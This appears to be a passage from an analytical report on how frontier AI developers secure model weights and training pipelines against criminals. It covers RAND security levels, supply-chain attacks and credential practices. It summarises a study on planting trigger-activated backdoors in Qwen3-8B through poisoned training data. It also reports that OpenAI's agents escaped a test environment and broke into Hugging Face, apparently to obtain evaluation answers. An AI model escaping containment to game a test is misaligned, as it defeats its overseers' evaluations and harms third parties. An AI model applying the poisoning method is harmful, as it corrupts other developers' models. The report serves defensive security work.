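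An intruder who keeps control of the laptop is much more dangerous, because requests then come from the right device and place. The most important obstacle becomes the lack of standing access. The intruder has to request access, which involves another person, or wait for the engineer to request it. Anthropic makes people with privileged cloud accounts sign in again every hour. Copying a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second takes 2.2 hours, so if the transfer stops when each session ends, the intruder would need the engineer's physical key to confirm two more logins.

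The controls multiply each other's effect only if they fail independently. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an intruder had a 20% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be:

| Independent layers | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 8 | 0.0003% |

In practice, layers of control often share a weakness. An attacker who controls the laptop defeats both the device rule and the location rule, and an administrator who can edit permissions, approval rules and the approved-software list might defeat most of the controls in the table. A developer should therefore protect its administrators' accounts at least as carefully as the weights.

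### What the developers have published

Anthropic gives the most detail about its controls. Its May 2025 announcement mentioned more than 100, and its risk reports of February and August 2026 list the ten it considers notable, most of which appear in the example above. The list specifies what each control does, but not how widely it applies or how many people can reach the weights.

Anthropic says the controls target most attackers who don't work for a state, including criminal gangs. They don't cover "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic therefore doesn't claim to withstand an engineer who could request the files and takes a gang's bribe, although two-party authorisation might well stop that engineer. Until May 2025, the explicit exclusion covered only highly sophisticated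 insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic widened it that month, when it also switched on these protections.

Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider also matters for cloud hosts. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the company's promise to resist corporate espionage must cover espionage teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run the machines, and that it probably can't keep that promise. The argument is strong if an espionage team could use its employer's physical and administrative access. But some of the host's staff would count as sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic could reply that it never promised to stop them. The paper still identifies a real gap, because a criminal could bribe or impersonate the same staff.

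OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, when it could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for weights. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company encrypts Astra's checkpoints, restricts access to them, and paused internal work until it met the new rules. Neither document explains who holds the keys or whether the weights stay encrypted during use. Since at least 2024, OpenAI has also required several people to approve access to storage with sensitive research weights.

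The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets security targets but doesn't list controls. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals and is one level below what RAND recommends against criminal syndicates. Google may well do more than the framework recommends, but readers can't tell from the framework itself.

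xAI stated in its risk management framework of August 2025 that its security was sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. It gave few details to support this. It discovered Xuechen Li's alleged copying in the same month. An insider who takes code isn't the same as an outsider who takes weights, but the case is a reason to want more than a statement.

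| Developer | Specific about weights | Stated without detail, or only promised | Outside checks made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ten named controls, and the attackers they don't cover | Isolated environments for running models; data-centre security | Reviews of other parts of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Checkpoint encryption; approval by several people | "Enhanced" access controls and weight protection | None found for weight controls |
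| Google DeepMind | Target security levels | Which controls it uses to meet them | None found for weight controls |
| xAI | Very little | Protection against non-state attackers | None found for weight controls |

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some evidence that they devoted substantial resources to security in 2026. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company stopped some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and network controls, and held back certain larger runs until late August. OpenAI did this after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, so its main concern was what the models might do, but the same controls also make it harder for a person to steal the weights.

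Anthropic aims to finish a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. The deadline makes this promise easier to judge, but outsiders can't check most of the list because Anthropic publishes only a redacted version of its roadmap and reports on its own progress. The main penalty for missing the target is embarrassment. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that Anthropic has said falling short would reflect poorly on it.

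The closest thing to an outside check is METR's review of parts of Anthropic's reporting. METR (2026) assessed the February risk report's section on automated research. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw an unredacted report on whether a model might sabotage its developer's work. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and, according to ai.rud.is, found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A similar exercise in which testers start with one engineer's laptop and try to reach the weights would be more informative about theft, and a developer could publish the result without revealing how its defences work.

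## Protecting code, data and training runs

An intruder who gets into the systems that produce a model can often change code and data as well as copy them. Developers protect these systems by locking outside software to specific versions, waiting before they install new releases, using credentials that soon expire, and keeping signed records of where code and data came from. Each measure would have interrupted at least one documented attack in 2026, but attackers also got around several of them. No developer has reported that criminals altered a model's training. In experiments on small models, though, researchers have planted hidden behaviour using data that had little or no effect when they tested it alone.

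### The training pipeline

Developers first collect data, including text and code from the web, licensed material, and examples written by contractors. Engineers write the code that cleans the data and trains the model, and a build system combines that code with outside packages. The training cluster then runs the finished program for weeks and saves checkpoints to storage. Evaluators test the checkpoints, and the developer uses the scores to decide what to train next and whether to release the model.

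| Stage | What an intruder could steal | What an intruder could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Commissioned examples, licensed text, personal information | Examples, to teach the model a hidden behaviour |
| Code | Training methods, credentials left in files | The rules that reward the model's answers |
| Build system | Publishing and signing credentials | The finished program, while the source code stays clean |
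| Training cluster | Weights in memory, logs of the run | The data or settings of a run in progress |
| Checkpoint storage | Complete weights | A checkpoint, by replacing it with a modified one |
| Evaluation | Keys to models, test questions and answers | Scores, so that a flawed model passes |

Build systems attracted the most attacks in 2026, because they hold many credentials and few people monitor them. Evaluation systems were also exposed. The keys stolen in the first Fireworks breach came from evaluation jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

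No criminals were involved in the Hugging Face case, but tampering at such a supplier could spread to the many developers who download models and datasets from it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

### Fixed versions and delays

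A build system can fetch whichever version of a tool currently has a label such as "latest", or one exact version. The safest way to specify an exact version is by the file's fingerprint, because then nobody can swap the file unnoticed.

On 31 March 2026, the process that signs OpenAI's Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of the Axios library while it had access to a signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) attributes this to two mistakes: the process identified code by a label that could be moved to new code, and it set no minimum age for new packages. OpenAI concluded from the timing that the malware probably didn't get the certificate, but replaced the certificate anyway. The Hacker News (2026) attributes the Axios attack to a North Korean group, though a criminal gang could have exploited the same mistakes.

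LiteLLM made a similar mistake with the Trivy scanner. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), say the company's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy because nobody had pinned it to a specific version. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), people who used its official container image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, escaped the March attack because the image used pinned versions of its dependencies.

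Engineers still have to update sometimes, and waiting before they install a new release protects them. The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for about 40 minutes in March. In another attack on LiteLLM on 21 October, the malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. The altered Claude Code extension was on Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. Engineers who waited a day before installing new releases would have avoided all three.

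A delay would also have blocked the TanStack download, which happened 41 days after the Axios incident, when OpenAI had not yet introduced a delay on every device.

A delay on updates has to cover everything that updates itself, because a setting in the package installer may not apply to editor extensions or container images. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that container images labelled "latest" and "main-stable" carried the malicious October build for almost an hour after PyPI removed it.

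Waiting to update also delays fixes. FutureSearch, whose engineer first reported the March attack, made a habit of staying a release or two behind on LiteLLM, and then deployed an old version with a billing fault that had been fixed three weeks earlier. The delay is riskier when the fix closes a security hole. LiteLLM initially suspected that the October intruder had entered one of its internal systems through a recently patched flaw.

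Developers therefore need a quick exception for urgent fixes, but an attacker might abuse it by presenting a malicious version as an urgent fix. LiteLLM instead plans to distribute fixes for the worst flaws privately before publishing them, because attackers can use AI agents to turn a public fix into an attack before customers have upgraded.

### Credentials that expire

Before the March attack, LiteLLM kept its publishing credentials as permanent settings that programs in its build system could read. If LiteLLM had used credentials that were each issued for one job and expired soon afterwards, the malware in Trivy would probably have found nothing it could use later.

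Grafana Labs' published timeline of its breach shows how much credential expiry can matter. The TanStack malware stole Grafana's credentials on the evening of 11 May, and Grafana replaced all but one, which it missed. Attackers used that one to start copying Grafana's repositories about 66 hours after the malware first ran. A credential that lasted an hour would have expired by then. Grafana now uses a system that issues temporary tokens with narrow permissions.

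Expiring credentials would also have interrupted the attack on Cursor, where credentials in session records mostly from 2025 still worked in autumn 2026. But their lifetimes have to be short, because after the October attack on LiteLLM, the thieves began testing stolen cloud keys within about four and a half hours.

Short-lived publishing tokens did not prevent the attack on TanStack. The malware was already running inside the release process and took the token as soon as the system created it, and the attackers used it at once.

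LiteLLM had started moving to temporary publishing credentials after March, but in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. An attacker who could control what the pipeline published didn't need to steal a publishing credential. LiteLLM said in an early account, parts of which it later corrected, that the attacker had used one engineer's account to change the release process, another's to approve the release and a third's to delete the records. Requiring two people to authorise a release doesn't stop an intruder who can find both people's tokens in the same log.

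### Separate networks for building and training

In March, LiteLLM ran its tests, security scans and publishing in one shared environment, so malware in the scanner could read the publishing credentials. Dholakia and Jaff announced that the company would split this work across four isolated environments. If it had done so earlier, a compromised scanner could still have given false results but couldn't have published anything.

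An AI developer can apply the same idea to training by letting the training cluster accept only programs that have passed through review and the build system. The build system has no permission to read checkpoints. Malware on an engineer's laptop or a build server then has to get into the finished program before it can reach the weights. These controls make every change to research code take longer.

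Keeping customers' data off the development machines would have reduced the damage in the second Fireworks breach, though it wouldn't have kept the attackers out.

### Signed records of code and data

Build systems can produce a signed record of which repository a program came from and which process built it. The malicious TanStack packages had valid records of this kind. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for these records, an outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automated check ran the proposed code with too many permissions. That code left altered files in a store shared with the release process, which later built packages from them. The records therefore correctly named TanStack's own repository and release process.

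SLSA's Level 2 requires a hosted service to sign the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing identity. Some reports said the TanStack packages met Level 3, but the service that built them lacked this isolation. The SLSA project argues that Level 3 would have stopped the attack. That seems right, since the attack depended on a shared store, but Level 3 wouldn't have corrected the permissions that let the outsider's code run.

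Another, simpler warning sign was that both release runs that published malicious packages had failed. According to SLSA, an alarm for packages published by a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes.

Build records were more useful in the October attack on LiteLLM. The record for the container image listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". Customer software that compared the two names would have rejected the image, though the same check would have passed every TanStack package.

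Developers can also check training data for tampering by having the supplier sign a fingerprint of each batch, then verifying it before every training run. This would expose a batch altered after delivery, but not one that a dishonest contractor wrote or an intruder changed before the supplier signed it. If a supplier later reports a breach, the developer can also use records of these checks to identify which models used its data.

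### Limits on coding agents

The engineer who discovered the March attack on LiteLLM had not asked to install the package, which a plugin for the coding tool Cursor downloaded automatically. Rules about approved packages therefore have to cover coding agents and their plugins as well as people. This makes the agents less useful because they cannot freely download the packages a task needs.

Extensions need similar rules. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the altered extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it. It sent the attackers the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials, which showed them which machines were worth returning to. According to TecnoAndroid, the attackers changed only the copy that fed Cursor's marketplace. A company that checked each extension's fingerprint against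 Anthropic's copy would have noticed the difference.

Limits on what agents can read may matter even more, because their logs can collect credentials. LiteLLM found that Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, so a server that records responses also stores working tokens. LiteLLM initially thought the October attacker had found the engineers' tokens this way. Cursor's session records had the same problem.

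A developer can run each agent in an isolated environment with a temporary token for one repository, and remove credentials from logs before storing them. These measures would have stopped the Cursor attacker from getting past the session records, and might also have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM.

### Tampering with a model's training

Grafana's intruder used the stolen access to change code a few hours before starting to copy it. Grafana reversed the changes, and Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the production code that users receive. Reaching that conclusion took about a month. Engineers scanned 1,200 repositories, reviewed 2,300 proposed changes in one critical repository, and stopped non-critical releases for more than a week.

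Checking a model would be harder, since nobody can read its weights and see everything the training data taught it. An attacker could create a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as a particular name, with an unwanted behaviour. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor. An attacker who changed the training code could insert the examples as the program loads the data, leaving the stored data unchanged.

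Inspecting the data may not reveal the problem either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

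The extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists for just as many steps produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German. In the large mixture, about 500 poisoned lists were enough for the model to start learning the behaviour.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned lists alone don't show the model whether to connect German with Michael or with number lists in general. The ordinary lists show that number lists don't call for German, which leaves Michael. Their simplified formula for the share of the behaviour that the model learns is:

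$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to train the model to connect the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. The researchers chose these values to illustrate the pattern, so the close match with the measured 72% isn't independent evidence.

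The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, but more weakly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at simple tasks, each with an instruction that invited the cheating. When given that instruction with other questions, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. Replacing most of the examples with clean ones raised this to 15.7%, while the rate under an ordinary instruction stayed close to the untrained model's.

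These results come from fine-tuning two small language models and training a simple image classifier on data built for the purpose. The researchers didn't test the much longer pretraining that produces a frontier model, or full fine-tuning of larger models. The formula also doesn't explain why one of the models learned German without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

An outsider would find the number lists difficult to use, because this kind of hidden transfer works only if the same original model writes the lists and learns from them. A thief with stolen weights could meet that condition. Another experiment didn't require a shared original model. The researchers trained the model on outdated bird names for a user named Michael. Adding modern names for other users raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9%.

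A developer that tests each supplier's data separately could miss a backdoor that appears only after the datasets are mixed. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a dataset's source, such as its template or tags, before combining them, but they haven't tested this.

Criminals have less reason to tamper than states do, because they can make money from stolen data immediately, while a backdoor might take months to pay off. A gang could still claim to have altered the data and demand payment to reveal where. A developer without reliable records would struggle to disprove the claim.

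### What developers require of suppliers

Frontier developers publish little about the security terms in their contracts. The clearest statement predates the 2026 attacks and followed a theft in November 2025, when intruders took data about some of OpenAI's users from the analytics company Mixpanel. Mixpanel learned of the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data 16 days later. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) announced that the company had stopped using Mixpanel, was expanding its security reviews of suppliers and was raising its requirements for all of them, but it didn't list those requirements.

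OpenAI's statements after the Axios and TanStack attacks mostly concern its own systems, though it promised to invest more in checking the integrity and origin of outside software. Anthropic's terms limited what partners could use Mythos Preview for, but this wouldn't stop a thief with a partner's login.

The 2026 cases suggest other useful terms. One could require data firms to delete old records by a fixed date, which would also have helped in Cursor's case, because its old session records were still in the storage it shared with Fireworks. Another could give evaluators a separate permission for each model. A third could require hosts to warn customers as soon as they suspect a breach, before they know its extent. Infobae reports that the hosting platform Northflank did this on 30 October after an alert from Wiz, telling customers to assume that attackers had all their stored settings and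 to replace every credential.

Companies generally cut off access quickly once they know about a problem. They lose most of the time before that:

| Case | From first access to warning | From warning to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors using Mythos Preview | About two weeks | 90 minutes |
| Notion, after the second Fireworks breach | Nine days | One day |
| Grafana Labs, after the TanStack attack | Four and a half days | 11 hours for credentials known to be affected, 39 hours for all that might be |

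UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats* reports that Notion disconnected from Fireworks on 3 November, deleted the data it had stored there and stopped using the service. Network Security Magazine reports that Cursor also moved its models' traffic elsewhere. Neither step could recover what the attackers had already copied. Cursor told customers about the attack on 30 October but, according to Inc. Russia, was still blocking the attackers two days later.

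## How strong the defences are against criminals

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably stop most criminals from stealing their model weights, but they might not stop a well-funded gang or an employee who takes a bribe. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level on RAND's five-level scale at which a developer should be able to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. There is no public evidence that criminals have reached either company's weights, though few seem to have tried. AI is making skilled break-ins much cheaper, so today's defences may not be enough in a year. Stronger defences would slow research, but some experts want governments to require them.

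### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by the people, skill, time, money and existing access they can put into a single operation. It numbers its security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match, so a developer at SL3 should be able to stop attackers in OC1, OC2 and OC3.

| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Level that should stop them |
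|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; attacks on anyone with weak defences | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Lone professionals; capable gangs on low-priority jobs | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, with major attack infrastructure or existing access | SL3 |
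| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Criminals fall into the first three classes, OC1 to OC3, and a gang can change class between attacks. TeamPCP's poisoned packages infected whoever installed them, which fits OC2 despite how much the group stole. LAPSUS$ is closer to OC3 because it reportedly chose Mercor deliberately. RAND cites LAPSUS$'s 2022 theft of Microsoft source code as a severe breach at a company that had invested heavily in security.

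Insiders belong in OC3 even when they act alone and have little money. The Discord group that used Mythos Preview had little money, but one member's contractor login made it a much more serious attacker than its skills alone would have made it.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

To work out what each class can do, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights or get closer to them, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority. The last column below gives example cases, most of which happened after RAND published its list in 2024.

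| Group | Routes | Examples | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, known or unknown | LastPass, through an outdated media program |
| Misusing existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, finding exposed keys | The first Fireworks breach |
| Undermining the access system | 4 | Flaws in login or encryption software | The flaw that gave contractors a key to Mythos Preview |
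| Going around the main defences | 3 | Wrong settings, a less protected copy | The open database that revealed Mythos Preview |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, distillation | The malicious models Wiz uploaded to three hosts |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals leaking from equipment | None public at a frontier developer |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-ins | None public at a frontier developer |
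| Supply-chain attacks | 3 | Poisoned code, suppliers with access | TanStack |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate | Peter Williams's sale of hacking tools |

The experts then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score estimates how likely one operation using that route is to succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief still needs other attacks to steal them.

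RAND used the scores to assign most defensive measures to security levels. A measure that blocks a particular route goes in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that route. Eight routes scored 1 for all criminals and insiders but higher for states, so a developer that worries only about criminals can largely ignore those eight. RAND then adjusted the lists with the experts, mainly to add backup defences in case others fail.

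The experts agreed much more about less capable attackers than about states, so the scale is more reliable for criminals than for states. They disagreed most about physical attacks, suppliers and human intelligence. This also makes the scale less reliable for judging criminals, because a gang might use bribery or suppliers to avoid a developer's best defences.

### What each level requires

A company can meet much of SL1 by using modern cloud services with sensible settings, such as two-factor authentication. RAND considers this enough to stop only the most trivial attackers. SL2 requires good industry practice throughout the company and outside security reviews. It does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

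At SL3, the developer must assume the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The developer cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and gives the rest a restricted interface. Its suppliers must be about as secure as it is. It also hires an elite outside team to attack it. The team has access to the design and code of the defences, and its exercises include playing a disloyal employee.

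SL4 isolates the storage that holds the weights, limits outgoing data with hardware and uses confidential computing where available. It should stop most standard operations by the leading state groups, which can run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 should stop even the most capable states' top-priority operations. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 is currently impossible.

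RAND defines SL3 as a system that can "likely thwart" syndicates and insiders, and describes the listed measures as a minimum, so reaching that level doesn't guarantee protection. It also says that the levels are not a standard or a compliance regime, so a developer can't simply be certified at SL3.

RAND's scale also covers only theft of the weights and leaves out source code, tampering and misuse of a model through its normal interface. A developer could therefore meet SL3 and still lose its training code or let strangers query an unreleased model, as happened with Mythos Preview.

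### The ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic

Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that security assessments had placed both companies at or slightly below SL3, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it could not independently verify this. News accounts of the ratings don't identify the assessors, the dates of the assessments, or the requirements each company missed.

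Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes her as saying the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", a level she considers far too low to stop a state such as China. Ynet, an Israeli news site, points out that Gupta's report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

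Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. Anthropic said it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, and called protection against states a national security problem that companies and governments must solve together. Its spokesperson also told the newspaper about a delay to the company's next model and new limits on the computers used for development. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

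According to Gupta, Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods. The company added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level of protection.

That admission makes the newspaper's account more credible, because RAND's SL3 requires protection against insiders as well as gangs. By its own description, Anthropic is somewhat below SL3, where the two unnamed sources placed it. OpenAI hasn't published as clear a statement of which attackers it expects to stop, so its rating depends more on the sources and Rosen.

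Earlier assessments found similar or weaker defences. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put most developers at SL2 or SL3. An April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, summarised in War on the Rocks (2025), found serious weaknesses at every stage of model development and described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre. Such an attack wouldn't steal a model, but a gang could afford it and demand money not to carry it out.

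### Whether SL3 would keep criminals out

Gupta concludes from the ratings that the companies' protections can deter cybercriminals. That follows only if the companies have reached SL3. A company just below SL3 lacks some of the listed measures against syndicates and insiders, and the risk depends heavily on which ones. Failing to sweep the building for unauthorised devices doesn't help a remote gang, but letting too many employees read the weights gives the gang more accounts to steal and more people to bribe.

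Rosen wants the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and limit employees' access, which suggests that the gap may lie in these areas. RAND already requires a version of the last two at SL3, so criminals may be able to exploit the weak points. But Rosen was describing what it would take to stop a state, so the companies might have done enough in these areas to stop a gang.

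Even a developer that met every SL3 requirement could lose its weights if enough gangs tried. RAND makes the same point about its scores, which estimate the chance that one operation succeeds. If each serious operation had an assumed 2% chance and a developer faced 20 of them in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

With a 0.5% chance per operation, it would be about 10%. Nobody outside the companies knows either number, and a developer that learned from each failed attack would face a lower risk than the formula gives. The calculation still shows why "likely" is a weak guarantee when a thief needs to succeed only once.

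The break-ins of 2026 are mixed evidence. Criminals got into OpenAI's code repositories, and contractors used Mythos Preview without permission, but neither group reached any weights. This could be because the weights were reasonably well defended or because nobody tried hard to take them. TeamPCP collected credentials from anyone it could infect, and the Discord group wanted to play with new models, so neither resembled a team of ten professionals spending months on one target.

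These cases are evidence that Anthropic doesn't meet all of SL3. RAND expects suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, and Anthropic's contractors could access models they didn't need for their work.

The absence of known thefts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Take four leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI) over the three years from 2024 to 2026, which makes 12 developer-years. If each had the same yearly chance $p$ of losing weights to criminals, and every theft became public, the chance of seeing none would be $(1-p)^{12}$. That falls to 5% when:

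$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/12} \approx 0.22$$

Three years without a known theft rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly theft risk above about 22% per developer. If half of all thefts stayed secret, that limit would rise to about 44%. The real risk is probably far below either figure, because criminals have easier ways to make money, but three years is too short a period to establish that.

### How AI changes what a gang can do

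RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time and money, and AI reduces how much of each an attacker needs. In the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to take over the simulated company network. RAND defines an OC1 attacker as having several days and $1,000, which is enough money for five such runs.

The test doesn't show that an amateur could now break into OpenAI. The model ran without safeguards, which a criminal with an ordinary account can't arrange. It also started with extra access and had no human defenders to avoid, whereas a gang attacking a real developer would have to get in first and then avoid the people and software watching for intruders.

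Defenders could make a large difference. Suppose a security team had an assumed 10% chance of catching the intruder in each hour. The chance that a 15.4-hour intrusion would finish unnoticed would be:

$$(1 - 0.10)^{15.4} \approx 0.20$$

At 5% an hour it would be about 45%. An attacker could pay for more attempts, but each failure would warn the defenders, so later attempts would probably be harder. An AI agent may also be easier to notice than a careful person, because it tries many things quickly and most of them leave traces in the logs. The test couldn't measure this because it gave the models no reason to avoid detection.

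Criminals will probably have access to models with similar abilities but no safeguards fairly soon. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, anyone with enough hardware could run one as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about spring 2027.

Attacks outside the laboratory are getting faster too. In one case Google described, attackers used AI to build and run a credential-theft campaign in under six hours. Such a campaign could start after a security team goes home and end before anyone returns, which is one reason RAND requires qualified staff to be available at all times from SL2 upward. In a report of 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of AI agents that work on their own.

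Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) argues that AI speeds up every stage of an attack, so attackers can cover more targets in more depth with fewer resources. Anthropic considers this a larger danger than AI that finds software flaws at scale, which it thinks gets too much attention from many commentators. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate whose agents stole thousands of login tokens in a day and a half is an example. Stealing tokens is an old crime, but a theft of this size would once have taken one person much longer or required several accomplices.

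States use methods that criminals could copy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) describes an AI system run by a group that resembles Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-backed hacking team. When security software caught its malware, the system rewrote the code until it got through. A developer that relies on recognising known malware would have little protection against this. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a test in July 2026, so some models can already hack targets outside a simulation.

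AI may also give gangs some attack routes that mostly only states used to have. One of RAND's 38 routes is a steady supply of unknown software flaws. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about who had such a supply in 2024, and a model like Mythos Preview could provide it. Criminals with open-weight models can already turn published fixes into attacks before users receive the fixes, which is easier than finding unknown flaws.

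Good AI helps a gang mainly in the digital part of OC4. It can write a convincing message to an employee, but someone still has to deliver the bribe or enter the data centre. Unlike an intelligence agency, the gang still can't tap a country's cables and has no legal cover if the police find it. A developer's defences against physical attacks and planted employees therefore matter as much as before.

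Limits on outgoing data slow theft even when AI speeds up the break-in. An AI agent may need hours instead of weeks to reach the weights, but at 1 megabit per second a terabyte still takes 93 days to leave the network. These limits become more valuable as break-ins get faster, because they are among the few defences that don't depend on the intruder's skill.

These changes also affect what an SL3 rating means. RAND based the level on what syndicates could do in 2024 and warned that its scores might change substantially. A developer that meets the same list of measures in 2027 may stop fewer syndicates than it would have in 2024. To maintain the same protection, its security team will have to keep adding defences even if the rating doesn't change.

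### What AI does for defenders

Developers can use the same abilities to find weaknesses in their own systems. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI is now finding across the industry.

The number is encouraging, but it also shows how much was wrong at one of the most security-conscious developers. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the issues were serious. If one in a thousand could have helped a thief get closer to the weights, there would have been 18 openings, and an attacker may need only one or two. We also can't tell from the figure how many issues remain.

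The security specialist who writes as ekr (2026) argues in a draft policy paper that AI currently favours attackers and may continue to do so for some time. This argument is convincing for most companies, which depend on other people's software and install fixes slowly. Frontier developers are better placed because they can use a new model to find flaws in their own systems months before any criminal gets something comparable. They lose this advantage if they find flaws faster than their engineers can fix them.

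AI could also make close monitoring affordable. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day, far too many for people to read. At an assumed tenth of a cent per event, a model could examine all of them for $6,000 a day. This wouldn't have been practical in 2022, when Linwei Ding was copying documents, but it might have flagged that his badge was in California while his laptop was in China. People would still have to investigate the model's false alarms.

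Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude is helping to write. That would reduce the risk from poisoned packages, which reached OpenAI through code written outside the company. But RAND advises companies at SL1 to use established security products, because products they build themselves are likely to introduce new flaws. A developer with far more money and strong models can probably do better, but fewer outsiders will look at private code, so it may contain mistakes that no outsider reports.

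Criminals can also attack the AI agents a developer uses for defence. Nobody knows how to completely secure an agent that reads material from outsiders, as ekr points out, and a monitoring agent has to read such material, including files an intruder has written to mislead it. Malware authors have already tried to make AI scanners refuse to read their code. A developer can reduce this risk by letting the agent raise alarms but not change permissions or access the weights.

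AI probably helps a frontier developer more than it helps the criminals attacking it, at least while the developer has the better model and uses it on its own defences. The advantage is much less certain for the contractors and smaller hosts the developer depends on. They may have to wait for the public version of a model, with safeguards that also block some defensive work, which would make RAND's rule about suppliers harder to meet.

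### The cost of stronger security

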